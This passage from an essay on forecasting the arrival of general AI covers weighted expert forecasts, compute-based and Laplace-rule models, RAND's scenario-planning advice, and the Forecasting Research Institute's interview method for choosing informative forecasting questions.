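| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| **Combined by weight** | | **57%** | **2045** |

The staff gave Samotsvety, eight of whose members had submitted forecasts, five times as much weight as a survey of 738 AI researchers. Samotsvety and Metaculus both had public track records, though Epoch AI pointed out that the accuracy of Metaculus users' long-term AI forecasts was unclear.

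The weights made little difference to the result. Combining the five forecasts by the same method with equal weights gives a 53% chance by 2050 instead of 57%. Epoch AI cut the combined weight of the two forecasts with late dates from two-fifths to one-fifth, but those two were already a minority, and the other three were close together. Weights matter most when forecasters disagree strongly, as Helen and Ivan do.

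### Models and trends

Another response to the lack of track records is to rely less on people's judgment. Simple rules have often forecast better than experts, including on politics and energy costs. A model's assumptions are also explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast date changes.

Epoch AI's staff trusted Cotra's "biological anchors" model most. It estimates how much computing power training a general AI might take by comparison with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning, or the whole of evolution, then projects when companies will be able to afford that much. The computing estimates differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and Cotra weighted them by judgment.

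A second model treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession. If n attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

chance of success = m / (n + m + 1)

If we count one failed attempt at general AI a year from 1956 to 2019, or 64 in all, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81 (20%) chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. But the rule also implies that the first attempt had a 50% chance, which is absurd for AI in 1956. Assuming a 1% chance for the first attempt lowers the result to 9%. Nobody has data on the right starting chance, so someone has to choose it by judgment.

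The models also disagree more than the people do. Epoch AI reviewed five models, and the dates by which they give a 50% chance range from 2052 to after 3000. Combining them with weights chosen by Epoch's staff gives a 27% chance by 2050, while weighting them equally gives 20%. Using models instead of experts therefore still requires a choice of weights.

New data can move a model's date a long way too. In 2020, Cotra's model gave a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses with updated trends put the central estimate around 2030. Anyone can trace this change to faster growth in computing power and better algorithms, which is a strength of the model. But a reader who trusted the model's date in 2020 would have been no better off than one who trusted a panel.

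### Planning without a calibrated date

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, are more sceptical. They think the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, and that experts "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction specifically". They advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as estimates to optimise around. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for general AI in the same way.

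They add that plans should include triggers for changing course. For example, if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research, governments should revise plans that assume general AI is far off.

This is sound advice for anyone tempted to plan around a single year, but planners still need probabilities. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if general AI arrives before 2030. On those figures alone, the programme is worth funding if general AI has more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. A government that declines to estimate the chance and doesn't fund the programme has acted as though the chance were lower. Planners who can afford to prepare for only some of their scenarios face this choice repeatedly.

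Sarma and colleagues also give forecasts some weight. They think trends in computing power are informative, and they count the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction sites and models as stronger evidence. But these sources are less independent than they look, because forecasters read one another. Hadshar quotes teams in the 2022 tournament that based their arguments for early dates partly on Cotra's model, the Metaculus forecast and the AI Impacts survey. If Cotra changes a date and others follow, three sources may move for the same reason.

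### Interviews that produce questions to score

Organisers can use both interviews and scored forecasts. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used interviews to find out which questions were worth scoring. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

Each interview began with the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the interviewer then asked which events would change it substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the chain had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously restricted people's lives in some country, for example by freezing assets that affect at least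 1% of the population for over a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. From this the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to change their mind once the answer is known. A simplified version of the calculation is:

expected change = chance of yes × change if yes + chance of no × change if no

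Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. An event with a 20% chance would raise that to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A more dramatic event might raise the risk to 60% but have only a 1% chance. Its absence would lower the risk by about half a point, so the expected change is only about one point. A question about the first event is therefore about eight times as useful to this forecaster.

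McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, which pick questions because people care about the answers. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues' questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). One popular question, about when machines would reach parity with human intelligence, scored close to zero because knowing the answer did little to change these superforecasters' views of extinction.

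The evidence is thin, because only eight people rated most of the questions and they had to judge many of them very quickly. The experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of concern. It also measured how much people expect to change their minds, and they may not actually do so. The researchers suggest checking this once the first questions resolve in 2030.

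Nobody has yet used the method for dates of general AI, but it would suit that problem well. It could supply short-run questions on which the two sides disagree, which the 2022 tournament had too few of. An interviewer could ask people who expect general AI by 2030 and people who expect it after 2050 what each group would be surprised to see by 2028. Suppose the first group gives some event a 70% chance and the second gives it 20%. If the event happens, the result favours the first group by 3.5 to one, and if it doesn't, the result favours the second by about 2.7 to one.

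The answers to such questions would still depend on the same overall pace of AI progress, so organisers would need to choose events with different causes, such as a robot doing a trade, a company replacing a whole department, or an AI learning an unfamiliar job over several months. Developing the questions is also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each lead to only one or two questions, and suggest that language models could help write the questions.
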